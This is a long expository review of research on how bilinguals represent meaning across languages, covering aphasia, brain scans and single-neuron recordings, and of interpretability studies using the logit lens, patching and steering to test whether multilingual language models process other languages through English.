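Evidence from brain injuries has caused a similar disagreement. Some bilinguals with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, lose one language and keep the other, which suggests separate systems, but this is uncommon. *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?* summarises a review by Michel Paradis of 132 cases published in the 1990s. In 61% of cases, the injury affected both languages similarly and both recovered at the same rate. In 18%, it affected one language more than the other, and only 7% of patients failed to regain one or more languages. Doctors are probably more likely to publish surprising cases,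 so the true share of similar losses may be higher.

Even a selective loss of one language is weak evidence that bilinguals represent meaning separately in each language. *Selective deficit of second language* describes an Arabic speaker who was more impaired in Hebrew than in Arabic. Someone who can name a chair in Arabic but not in Hebrew still has the concept of a chair, so the damage may have affected Hebrew words or access to them. In *Basque-Spanish Bilingual Aphasia*, Blanco-Elorrieta and Arantzeta (2025) tested a stroke patient who had trouble finding words in both languages, and concluded that the difficulty depended on how common a word was, not on its language.

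Brain injuries also test L1 mediation, which predicts that nobody should lose the first language and still understand the second. *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology* explains that Ribot proposed in the nineteenth century that the first language usually survives best, while Pitres thought that people tend to recover whichever language they knew best before the injury. A later review of 108 cases supported neither rule alone, so some patients presumably kept a second language better than their first. This counts against mediation in those patients, but many had probably used the second language for decades.

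### Six readers of Chinese and English

Catherine Chen's 2026 study, the main brain-scan evidence for the modulated view, compares the two languages within the same people. Her doctoral thesis, *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System* (2024), describes an earlier version in detail. Six native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English read eleven autobiographical stories in both languages, for over two hours per language. The stories came from an American radio programme, and professional translators produced the Chinese versions. Words appeared on a screen one at a time, each for as long as it lasted when read aloud.

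The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, Chen built an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a text. The model starts from a list of 300 numbers for each word, calculated so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Chen used lists that had been lined up across the two languages, so "table" and its Chinese translation have nearly the same numbers. The prediction is a weighted sum:

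predicted activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

The x's describe the words that appeared 2 to 8 seconds earlier, with separate weights for each delay. The w's are the voxel's weights, which the program estimates from ten of the stories and then tests on the eleventh. Chen first removed activity that simpler properties could explain, such as the number of words and how they sound and look. The remaining weights describe the voxel's tuning, which is the set of meanings it responds to.

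Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for how much it concerns places and one for how much it concerns quantities. "Distance" might be (0.6, 0.8) and "navigation" (0.9, 0.1). If a voxel has weights of 4 and 3 in English, its predicted activity is 4.8 for "distance" and 3.9 for "navigation". If its weights in Chinese are 2 and 0, the predictions are 1.2 and 1.8. The voxel responds to places in both languages, but its predicted activity is higher for "distance" in English and for "navigation" in Chinese.

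Chen measured this change by dividing each set of weights by its length and subtracting the Chinese result from the English one:

shift = w(English) / |w(English)| − w(Chinese) / |w(Chinese)|

In the example, dividing by length turns the English weights into (0.8, 0.6) and the Chinese weights into (1, 0), so the shift from Chinese to English is (−0.2, 0.6), mostly towards quantities. Without this division, a voxel that only responded more strongly in one language would count as having changed its tuning.

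The same regions represented meaning in both languages, and models built from English predicted responses to Chinese and vice versa. Chen also sorted points on the brain's surface into five groups by their tuning: family, communication, cognition, places, and numbers and names. Of the points the models predicted well, 81% fell into the same group in both languages. If the groups were equal in size and the assignments random, about 20% would match. The share that matched was above 70% in every participant, and measurement noise probably accounts for some of the mismatches.

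The tuning also shifted within the groups, mainly along a scale from numbers and collections ("three", "both") to actions and relationships ("leave", "boyfriend"). Areas that respond to family, communication and cognition leaned towards actions and relationships in English and towards numbers and collections in Chinese. Areas that respond to places, numbers and names did the opposite. For example, one voxel responded to places in both languages but favoured words like "four" in English and "moving" in Chinese.

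To separate real shifts from measurement noise, Chen looked for shifts that recurred across people. She mapped the shifts in five participants and checked the map against the sixth, repeating this for each person. The direction of the shifts agreed in all six, except in one participant for the areas that leaned towards numbers in English. Chen finished designing the analysis before looking at the last two participants' data. She also got similar results with a different set of word representations.

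This is good evidence that the shifts are not random, but it does not prove that English and Chinese caused them. Everyone read the same stories, so quirks of the translations could have affected all six brains in the same way. Chinese was also everyone's first language, so the shifts might reflect the difference between a first and a second language. Studying native English speakers who are fluent in Chinese could help to test this. Meaning explained a smaller share of the brain's response to English than to Chinese, perhaps because reading a second language requires more control.

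*Neural Assimilation and Accommodation in Trilinguals* gives some reason to think the similarity of brain activity across languages depends on which languages are compared. In native Chinese speakers who had learned English and Japanese, brain activity for Chinese was more similar to activity for English than to activity for Japanese. Differences in proficiency and age of learning did not fully explain this.

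The scans also test Annette de Groot's prediction that concrete words share more meaning with their translations than abstract words do. In *Cortical representations are similar across English and Chinese*, Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2025) analysed the same six people and found high similarity for both concrete and abstract concepts. Similarity was higher in voxels with a strong preference for either kind than in voxels without one. This contradicts the simplest version of de Groot's prediction, though voxels with a strong preference may just be easier to measure reliably.

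Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, used Chen's data to compare distances between brain responses instead of tuning. They took 24 sentences spread evenly through each story and measured how much brain activity differed between the sentences in each of the 276 pairs. Pairs that were far apart in Chinese tended to be far apart in English. A decoder trained on one language also recovered some of the meaning of stories in the other. Gradual changes over a story, such as fading attention, could also produce matching distances, although Guo and colleagues filtered out the slowest changes.

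### Single neurons in the hippocampus

Xinyuan Yan and colleagues found matching distances at a much finer scale, in recordings of hippocampal neurons published in *Cell* in 2026. An earlier study, *Single neuron recordings of bilinguals performing in a continuous recognition memory task* (2017), tested whether neurons in the hippocampus distinguish words by their form or by their meaning. Spanish–English bilinguals saw a list of words from both languages and decided whether each had come up before.

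Yan and colleagues used more natural language. All four patients listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language (Yan, 2026, *The tower that never fell*). Two also read short phrases aloud and held unscripted conversations with native speakers.

A few neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation. They fired a lot for both "friends" and "amigos", for example, and very little for "and" and "y". But these were usually only a handful in every hundred, and Baylor College of Medicine reports that the shared geometry remained when the researchers left them out of the analysis.

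Most neurons changed their tuning between languages, but nearly the same neurons contributed to the geometry in both, and to nearly the same degree. The readout axes differed, as in the rotation example. *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a direct test in which researchers calculated how to rotate the English responses onto the Spanish ones, then used that rotation to predict the response to a Spanish word left out of the calculation. The prediction succeeded, which it would not have done if the two languages had arranged their meanings in unrelated ways.

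Yan suggests that the different axes explain why hearing "gato" does not make a bilingual blurt out "cat". If so, the separation is incomplete, since Russian–English bilinguals who hear "shark" still glance at a balloon because the Russian word for it, "sharik", sounds similar.

The study has serious limits besides its size. The researchers recorded one of the four patients under general anaesthesia, after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe, though Dolan reports that this patient's results largely matched the others'. All four had learned English and Spanish, which are related languages, by about the age of five. The hippocampus is better known for memory than for language. People with severe damage to it can usually still hold a conversation, so understanding a sentence may not depend on the activity that Yan and colleagues recorded.

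Sameer Sheth, one of the senior researchers, said the brain may store meaning in "a language-independent format". Matching distances alone don't establish this. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble galaxies, whatever language a person speaks, so someone who had learned two separate sets of meanings would probably arrange both in much the same way. Similar arrangements appear even in speakers of different languages. The finding that the same neurons contribute to both languages is better evidence for a common store, but one group of neurons could also hold two sets of meanings. Researchers could test this by teaching a bilingual something new about an unfamiliar animal in English only, then checking whether the response to its Spanish name also changes.

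### Making plurals in two languages

Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026), in *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals*, studied grammar instead of word meaning. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce and can follow changes from one millisecond to the next. Their 23 participants were highly proficient in Spanish and English. A noun appeared on a screen, then a spoken cue told the participant what to do with it:

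| Word on screen | Spoken cue | Answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | two | boats | a plural with an added sound |
| boats | two | boats | a plural that is already on the screen |
| tuna | two | tuna | a plural with no ending |
| boat | say | boat | repetition only |

The Spanish trials worked the same way, with "un", "dos" and "di" as cues. Compared with repeating a noun, fitting it to a number changed activity in the left frontal and temporal lobes from around 100 milliseconds after the cue began. The affected areas were almost the same in the two languages, with an overlap of 0.94 in the frontal lobe and 0.91 in the temporal lobe on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

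A decoder trained to tell number trials from repetition trials in English also worked in Spanish, and vice versa. Decoding worked best when Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta allowed for a delay, because the pattern appeared about 110 milliseconds later in English. Participants also answered an average of 71 milliseconds faster in Spanish. Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta think this may be because Spanish plurals are more regular.

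A decoder trained on words like "boat" also worked on words like "tuna", whose plurals have no ending, so it was not just detecting an extra "s". Decoders trained on real words also worked on invented ones. Smithsonian magazine's *How Does a Bilingual Speaker's Brain Process Two Languages?* gives "paple" as an example. Since "paple" has no known translation, participants could not have produced the same pattern by going through its equivalent in their other language.

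However, the cue was a number word in every trial that required a singular or plural, and "say" or "di" in every repetition trial. The decoder could therefore have picked up the idea of a number, or the need to combine the noun with another word, as well as plural formation. The two languages would still share something, but it might not be a rule of grammar.

Spanish and English were also an easy case. Both add "-s" or "-es" to most nouns and leave some unchanged, and Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta chose only masculine Spanish nouns to make the match closer. Mirjana Bozic, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the study, considers it strong evidence but notes that the finding may not apply to pairs of languages that differ more. Cho and Brennan (2025) found some evidence that it could, as they were able to decode whether a word was singular or plural across Korean and English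 from recordings of people's brain activity while reading.

Chen and Blanco-Elorrieta (2026), in *Shared lexico-semantic representations in bilinguals*, later used a similar task to look for meaning and language at the same time. They report that they could tell from brain activity which language 22 Spanish–English bilinguals were using, even when the word on the screen was spelled the same in both. Information about word meanings also carried over between languages, first appearing 100 to 200 milliseconds after a word did. This supports the simplest explanation of the earlier conflict, that the brain represents which language is in use alongside meanings that both languages share.

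### The route to meaning in fluent speakers

Most of this evidence counts against L1 mediation in fluent bilinguals, but Catherine Chen's scans are weaker evidence against it than they might seem. If her participants had silently translated the English stories into Chinese, their brain activity would have looked much the same in both languages, which is roughly what she found. Her method also blurs activity over several seconds, so it would miss a Chinese word that came to mind briefly before the meaning of the English one.

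The other recordings are more informative. If "perro" gave access to meaning only by activating "dog", neurons that respond to "dog" should usually respond to "perro" too, but most of those recorded in the hippocampus did not. The results with invented words fit mediation even less well, at least for grammar. In the later magnetic recordings, shared meaning appeared early, which leaves little time for translation but does not show which came first. Together with the timing experiments on Chinese and Catalan speakers, these results make it unlikely that fluent bilinguals need their first language to understand their second.

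None of the three main studies included beginners. Chen's readers had started English between the ages of 2 and 11 and had lived in an English-speaking country for at least five years. The participants in the plural study rated their abilities close to the top of the scale in both languages. Evidence about less fluent speakers is thinner and points both ways:

- *Lexical Representations of the Native and Second Languages During L2 Word Reading* reports that Chinese words were represented across more of the brain when Chinese speakers judged the meanings of English words than when they only decided whether English words were real. The researchers suggest that participants may have relied on Chinese to reach the meanings, but also that the harder task may simply have made Chinese more active.
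- *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation* found no clear difference in brain activity between the two directions of translation in intermediate Japanese learners of English. This may mean that they went through concepts both ways, though a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

The choice between fully shared and modulated meaning is harder, because the results described as "language-independent" and "modulated by each language" overlap. Yan and colleagues emphasise distances that stay similar while tuning changes, whereas Chen emphasises small changes in mostly similar tuning. Tuning changed in most neurons but stayed similar in most voxels, which is possible because a voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose one neuron fires for "dog" and "gato", and its neighbour fires for "cat" and "perro". Neither treats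 a word and its translation alike, but a voxel containing both responds equally to all four words, so it appears tuned to animals in both languages. The two studies also examined different parts of the brain in different kinds of bilingual.

Similar distances are also compatible with some modulation, since distances can correlate strongly across languages and still differ in detail. The shifts Chen reported are the most direct evidence that these details depend on the language. They slightly favour the modulated view, but they come from six people who all learned Chinese first.

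## What each view predicts about a language model

Researchers can test the four views more directly in a language model than in a brain, because they can read and change any number in the model's hidden states. But they first have to restate each view as a claim about those numbers that an experiment could refute.

### Four descriptions of a hidden state

Let h(c, L) be the hidden state of a model that has just read a word for concept c in language L. For "petit", c is smallness and L is French. The claims below concern only the middle layers, because under every view the first layers can process French spelling and the last layers can select French words. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the middle layers show the largest gap in hidden-state similarity between pairs of translated sentences and pairs of unrelated ones.

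On the strictest interlingua view, the state depends only on the concept:

h(c, L) = m(c)

A looser version adds an offset o(L), which is the same for every concept in a language:

h(c, L) = m(c) + o(L)

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this kind, in which the concept and the language lie along perpendicular directions, so either can change without the other.

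For example, suppose "dog" is at (1, 0), "cat" is at (0.8, 0.6), and translating a word into Spanish adds (0, 3) to its position. "Perro" is then at (1, 3) and "gato" at (0.8, 3.6), so "dog" is much closer to "cat" than to "perro". But if a researcher subtracts each language's average from its words, "dog" and "perro" are both at (0.1, −0.3). Something similar happens in real models. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) sorted emotion words into groups by their hidden states. In the middle layers, 13–27% of translation pairs fell into the same group. After the researchers removed the part of each state that depended on the language, this rose to 61–81%, compared with 16–21% expected by chance.

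Separate clusters for each language are therefore compatible with an interlingua. In the example above, the second number alone identifies the language perfectly, although the two languages share every meaning. *Multilingual Learning Strategies in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Basirat, 2025), however, treats such clusters as a sign of coordinate bilingualism, in which each language has its own meanings.

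The modulated view adds a term that depends on both the concept and the language:

h(c, L) = m(c) + o(L) + r(c, L)

Unless r is limited, this equation can't be wrong, because r can make up any difference, so the view must also predict a pattern in r. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, by Kyle Mathewson, fits the equation to a Meta translation model, using words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. When the model read each word alone, the concept accounted for 45% of the variation in its internal states, the language for 26% and r for 30%. Some of that 30% is probably accidental. For example, "bark" can mean a tree's covering or a dog's sound, so its translations may not match. But as the modulated view predicts, r was somewhat similar for related concepts in the same language, such as eating and drinking, and not for unrelated ones.

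But a large r does not always mean that a language alters meanings. If Spanish is a rotated copy of English, as in the earlier example with "perro" at (0, 1), subtracting the averages leaves "dog" and "perro" at right angles. The whole mismatch ends up in r, even though the distances between meanings are the same in both languages. So researchers have to check for a rotation before interpreting r as a difference in meaning.

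On the go-between view, the state is the one that the closest English expression would produce:

h(c, L) = h(c′, English), where c′ is the meaning of that expression

On the transfer view, there is no common m. Each ordered pair of languages has its own mapping T from a state in one to a state in the other:

h(c, K) = T(L→K)[h(c, L)]

The transfer view is worth testing only as the claim that the model uses no single representation from which it can produce the word in every language. Otherwise, someone could always call the French states m(c) and describe every other language as a departure from French. Dumas and colleagues point out that a model with shared concepts needs one output mechanism per language, while a transfer model needs one for each pair of languages.

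### Five tests

The table shows what each view predicts, assuming English is the dominant language. Where the text below names no source for a prediction, the prediction is an inference from the equations, and supporters of the view might not accept it.

| Test | Interlingua | Modulated | Go-between | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does translation quality split into a source part and a target part? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No, unless all the mappings are equally good |
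| Does the model lose distinctions that English lacks? | No, unless m lacks them too | No | Yes | No |
| Does a concept patched in from any language work in any other? | Yes | Yes, with small changes | Yes, if English can express it | Only where the model has a mapping for that pair |
| Does the favoured language follow the share of training text? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Are facts learned in one language available in the rest? | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if English can express them | Only if the model translates them |

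The interlingua and go-between columns differ clearly only in the second row. The fourth row doesn't clearly separate them, because an interlingua can also lean towards the most common language.

### What additive scores can show

Brinton and colleagues derive the first prediction for an interlingua. If a model reads every language into one space and writes every language from it, translation quality q should depend only on how well it reads the source language S and how well it writes the target language T:

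q(S, T) = μ + α(S) + β(T)

Here μ is the average score, and α and β are the amounts by which each language raises or lowers it. Suppose French to German scores 30, French to Chinese 20 and Thai to German 24. Chinese scores 10 points lower than German as a target, so Thai to Chinese should score 14. If it scores 22, the extra 8 points come from something specific to Thai and Chinese.

Brinton and colleagues fitted this formula to BLEU scores for all 552 directions between 24 languages. It explained 93% of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B, a model built to be multilingual. This is good evidence against the transfer view. People have translated far more text between some languages than others, so separate mappings should differ a lot in quality.

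They also predicted BLEU from the model's scores on tests in each language, then checked whether adding the product of the two scores improved the prediction. It made almost no difference, but this check can't detect a special link between Spanish and Portuguese, because the product is the same for any two pairs whose languages have the same scores. The 7% and 12% that the first formula left unexplained are a better place to look for such a link.

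A useful comparison is how well the formula fits systems that treat each language pair separately. Birch, Osborne and Koehn (2008), in *Predicting Success in Machine Translation*, studied 110 statistical systems, one for each direction between 11 European languages. Three things predicted BLEU: how much the word order changed, how closely related the two languages were, and how complex the target language's word forms were. Each alone explained just over a third of the variation, and together they explained 75%. The first two are properties of a pair, so the pairing mattered.

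Even so, the additive formula might fit these systems fairly well. Birch and colleagues gave Finnish a relatedness of zero with all ten other languages, so the formula could attribute much of Finnish's difficulty to the language itself. Fitting the formula to their 110 scores would show how unusual 93% is.

Additive scores are no evidence against a pivot. Suppose a system translates through English, and gets French into English correctly 90% of the time and Thai 80%. From English, it gets German right 90% of the time and Chinese 70%. If errors are independent, the results are:

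| | Into German | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| From French | 81% | 63% |
| From Thai | 72% | 56% |

Given the other three figures, the additive formula predicts 54% for Thai to Chinese, close to the true 56%, even though every sentence has gone through English. An interlingua system with the same success rates for reading and writing would produce the same table. English itself should score well on either view, because the model has had the most training in it.

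The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to transfer. For example, a model that copies names unchanged may gain BLEU points when translating between languages with the same alphabet. The modulated view also predicts small pair effects, because translation should be easier between two languages that alter a concept in similar ways.

### Telling a pivot from an interlingua

When a concept has an exact English equivalent, c′ is the same as c, so the go-between equation gives every language the same state, as the strict interlingua equation does. For such a concept, measuring how similar the states are cannot distinguish the two views, however many languages are compared.

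Concepts that English can't express exactly are more useful tests. A model that goes through English should make the errors of pivot translation, such as guessing between Spanish "tú" and "usted" when the French has "tu", or confusing the animal bat with the baseball bat.

Getting "tú" right would be only weak evidence against a pivot, though. When two translation systems are chained through English, the second receives only the English text. But in a language model, attention can draw on the position of "tu" in every layer, so the level of politeness could reach the output separately while the rest of the meaning went through English.

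Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust ChatGPT when Your Question is not in English*, propose tasks whose correct answer can change under translation, such as recognising puns. A system that reasons only in its dominant language should give similar answers in every language, even where a pun exists in only one of them. A system with separate meanings for each language should give different answers. This is a reasonable way to tell those two systems apart, but it doesn't distinguish a pivot through the dominant language from an interlingua, because a pun depends on the form of a word, which a language-neutral representation would discard too.

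The other option is to intervene by removing whatever marks a state as English and checking whether translation from French to Chinese gets worse. On the go-between view it should, because the state for a French word contains that part and later steps depend on it. On the interlingua view, the removal should have little effect, because the French state contains the French offset instead. Since any large change might damage the output, a researcher would also have to remove an equally large part specific to another language, such as German, for comparison.

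Detecting English in a model's hidden states is not enough to show that the model works through English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared two ways of identifying the language of the same state and found that they often disagreed. Even if the two methods agreed, the English could just be active alongside the language in use, as the Chinese word "huo che" is when Chinese speakers read the English word "train".

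### What patching, training text and facts can separate

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity in one run with activity from another. Dumas and colleagues use it to derive a test of shared concepts against pair-specific translation. A researcher has the model read the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averages the five hidden states. The researcher then inserts the average into a prompt that asks for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. If the looser interlingua equation holds, the average is

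m(book) + the average of the five offsets

On the interlingua view, the average keeps the concept intact, so the model should write the Chinese for "book". On the transfer view, the average mixes five different states, and the model has no mapping for that mixture. Patching in the German state alone would be a weaker test, because the model might have a mapping from German to Chinese.

The modulated view also predicts success, and the average might work better than a single state. If r varies independently from one language to the next, averaging five languages shrinks it to about 45% of its usual size (1/√5). The go-between view predicts success too, since all five states would be the state for English "book". The test therefore excludes only transfer. It could distinguish a pivot from an interlingua if researchers used concepts without an English equivalent. Dumas and colleagues name one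 they did not study, German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

A pivot should be whichever language the model knows best. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) suggests that which languages dominate depends on the make-up of the training text, and describes several dominant languages, including English and Chinese, in BLOOM, a model trained on a multilingual mixture. However, an interlingua could produce the same pattern. A model trained mostly on English usually has to turn m(c) into an English word during training, so m(c) may end up closest to the stored vectors for English words. A match between the favoured language and the training text is therefore weak evidence for a pivot. If a model trained mostly on Chinese still favoured English, that would count strongly against the simplest pivot view.

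A fact is a useful test only if the model learned it in just one language. Nearly every language has texts stating that Paris is the capital of France, so a correct answer in Swahili could come from a Swahili text. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes the more informative case, in which a model can use knowledge in a language whose texts never contained it. This would be evidence against transfer but not against a pivot, because a model that processed Swahili by way of English would store Swahili facts in a form it could use in every other language.

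Worse performance in one language is harder to interpret, because a model could store each fact once and still misread more of the questions in that language. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with shared meanings should do equally well in every language. They found that ChatGPT answered 96% of 50 factual questions correctly in English and 68% in Chinese, and counted such gaps as evidence against shared meanings.

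### Reliance on English as competence grows

In the Revised Hierarchical Model, learners depend less on their first language as they become more proficient in the second. By analogy, a model that uses English as a go-between should rely on it less for languages it knows better. Researchers could measure this reliance by removing the English part of the hidden states and recording how much performance in another language drops. Within one model, the drop should be larger for Swahili than for French. Across copies of the model saved during training, the drop for French should shrink as the model's French improves. If English were a permanent pivot, the drop would not shrink in this way, and if the model had an interlingua from the start, the drop would be small at every stage.

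Researchers have to measure the model's competence in a language without using English, for example by how well it predicts ordinary Swahili text. If they used translation into English instead, a language that the model linked closely to English would count as one it knew well.

Mathewson also uses the same psychological model to predict that languages with more exposure should be more tightly connected to shared meanings. In the Meta translation model, the 40 languages with the most resources averaged a distance of 0.24 from the other languages, compared with 0.30 for the remaining 95. This fits the prediction, but it does not show whether the model relies on English. A model may place Swahili words inaccurately because it has seen few of them, whether or not it reaches their meanings through English.

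## Whether multilingual models work in English

A model trained mostly on English might turn a French question into something like English before answering it. To test this, researchers need a way to decide whether a hidden state counts as "English". Most have used the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020.

### Reading words from intermediate layers

A model normally applies its output step only to the last hidden state. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier ones, which is possible because hidden states have the same length in every layer:

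1. Run the model on a prompt and copy the hidden state h at the last position after one of the layers.
2. Rescale h in the way the model rescales its final state.
3. Give every token w a score by multiplying h by the token's stored vector u(w), number by number, and adding up the results: s(w) = u(w) · h.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with the usual formula and see which words come out on top.
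5. Repeat for the other layers.

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers. The first is positive for Chinese and negative for English, the second is the strength of the concept of a flower, and the third encodes context. The stored vector is (−1, 2, 0) for "flower" and (1, 1, 0) for 花, the Chinese word. A middle-layer state of (0, 2, 5) gives "flower" a score of 4 and 花 a score of 2, so if these were the only two words, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 0.88. But the state's first number is 0, so the state isn't English. "Flower" scores higher because the second number in its vector is larger. If later layers raise the state's first number to 2, the scores swap and the model writes 花. The 5 doesn't affect either score because both words' vectors have 0 in third place.

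Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt contained four words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth, such as French "fleur", without one. They chose words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read both probabilities directly. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the results went through three phases:

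- In layers 1–40, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary.
- In layers 41–70, the English word ("flower") was ahead.
- In layers 71–80, the Chinese word took over.

The smaller models showed the same order, as did a task in which the model had to fill in a missing word.

Wendler and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state in Llama-2 lies along directions that affect the choice of the next token. On a scale where a typical token's own vector scores 100%, hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end, so most of each state was not visible through the logit lens. They proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. This is a weaker claim than that Llama-2 thinks in English, and it makes English a pivot only in a loose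 sense.

Part of the English lead may also come from the model's token vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability usually rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words were. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model goes through English less when it has a single token for the word it needs.

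The logit lens also assumes that intermediate layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method is unreliable and fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. Its alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the layer's hidden states predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because the final output in their task was never English, so the correction could have learned to turn English-like states into Chinese ones and hidden the evidence they were looking for.

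### Content words and steering

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that English plays a stronger role. They had Llama-3.1-70B continue a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The lens showed the English nouns "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French ones, but it showed no English equivalents of grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

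They then had four models write 720 sentences each, and counted a word as routed through English if the lens showed its English equivalent. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs accounted for much of this. However, the lens can't distinguish a model that uses the English word to reach the Mandarin one from a model that activates both together, so these shares don't establish that the words were routed through English.

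Schut and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence, because they change the hidden states. To steer a model towards love, for example, a researcher subtracts its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes:

v = h(love) − h(hate)

h → h + γv, where γ sets the strength

Schut and colleagues built steering vectors for 72 target words from sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They counted steering as successful if the model used the target word in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if concepts were truly universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

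English vectors could steer best even in a completely shared space. If all five languages share one direction for "animal", each set of sentences gives an estimate of it with some error. The English estimate is probably the most accurate because the models have seen far more English, so it would steer best. The vectors from different languages did point in fairly similar directions, although part of each depended on the language. An English vector also works on Dutch text, which is evidence of sharing.

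Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in two languages. Accuracy stayed between the models' accuracy in each language, as expected if each state is a shared fact plus a language offset, but the models tended to answer in English. English might therefore be partly a default output language, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) supports this idea. When a model had to switch from English to Nynorsk, a form of Norwegian, the lens gave English function words a total probability of 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at 5–10% until layer 23 and reached 97% by layer 33. Activation patching gave a similar order. Function words have little content, so the model seems to lean towards English before it settles on the requested language.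 But English was the source language in these examples, so some of the English could be left over from the prompt.

### Models trained on less English

If English is favoured because it dominates the training text, other mixtures should favour other languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three models of the same size. Swallow is a version of Llama-2 that its developers trained further, mostly on Japanese, while LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The table shows which language the lens favoured in the middle layers when the model had to fill in a missing word:

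| Model | Training text | Japanese answer | French answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English | English | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2's, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese | English, some Japanese | English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Japanese | English | Japanese |

The LLM-jp results don't fit a single fixed pivot, since the favoured language depended on the answer's language. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model has two pivots and uses the one closer to the target language. Another possible explanation is that a state on its way to a Chinese word passes near the Japanese word for the same thing, because the two languages' words have similar stored vectors. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations.

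Zhong and colleagues also asked questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as the month in which the Japanese school year starts (April). In the middle layers, the lens first showed answers that fitted the culture of the model's favoured language, and the right answer came later. This suggests that the bias affects content as well as words. The mistake seems to have come from a strong association between schools and the American or European calendar. Translating the question into English would not have caused it, because the English version would still mention Japan.

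*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya-23-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. When the models translated from English into Chinese, English dominated most layers of Llama-3.1 and Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2. Aya-23 showed several languages at once, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, though English was still the strongest. English and Chinese were both part of the task, so their appearance is weak evidence of a pivot. Across 54 translation tasks, changing the output language significantly affected the lens results for 12 of 13 languages, while changing the input language did so for only 7. The lens therefore seems to show more about what the model is about to write than about how it has understood the input.

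*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) found that the early and middle layers of Qwen-3-32B leaned towards English, while those of BLOOM-7.1B did not. BLOOM's training text was much more multilingual, which would explain the difference. But the logit lens had already failed to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM, so this result needs a check with another method.

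### When two methods disagree

Bayazit and colleagues ran this check on up to 12 models and 27 languages. They compared two methods that decode words, the logit lens and the tuned lens, with one that uses only the position of a hidden state.

For the second method, they took hidden states from up to 100 texts in each language and fitted a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) to each language's states at every layer. The probability that a new state h belongs to language L is then

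q(L) = f(h, L) / Σ f(h, K), where the sum runs over every candidate language K

Here f(h, L) is the density of language L's states at h. A state can lie among the French states even when the lens decodes it as an English word.

They first used the lens on translations that had English as neither source nor target. English words competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The target language also became dominant earlier in Apertus.

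They then used exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the decoding methods, they had each model write short continuations from its intermediate layers and identified the language with a separate program. The logit lens showed even more English than in the translation test. The tuned lens showed more of the question's own language, perhaps because its training had removed the English signal, as Wendler and colleagues had feared.

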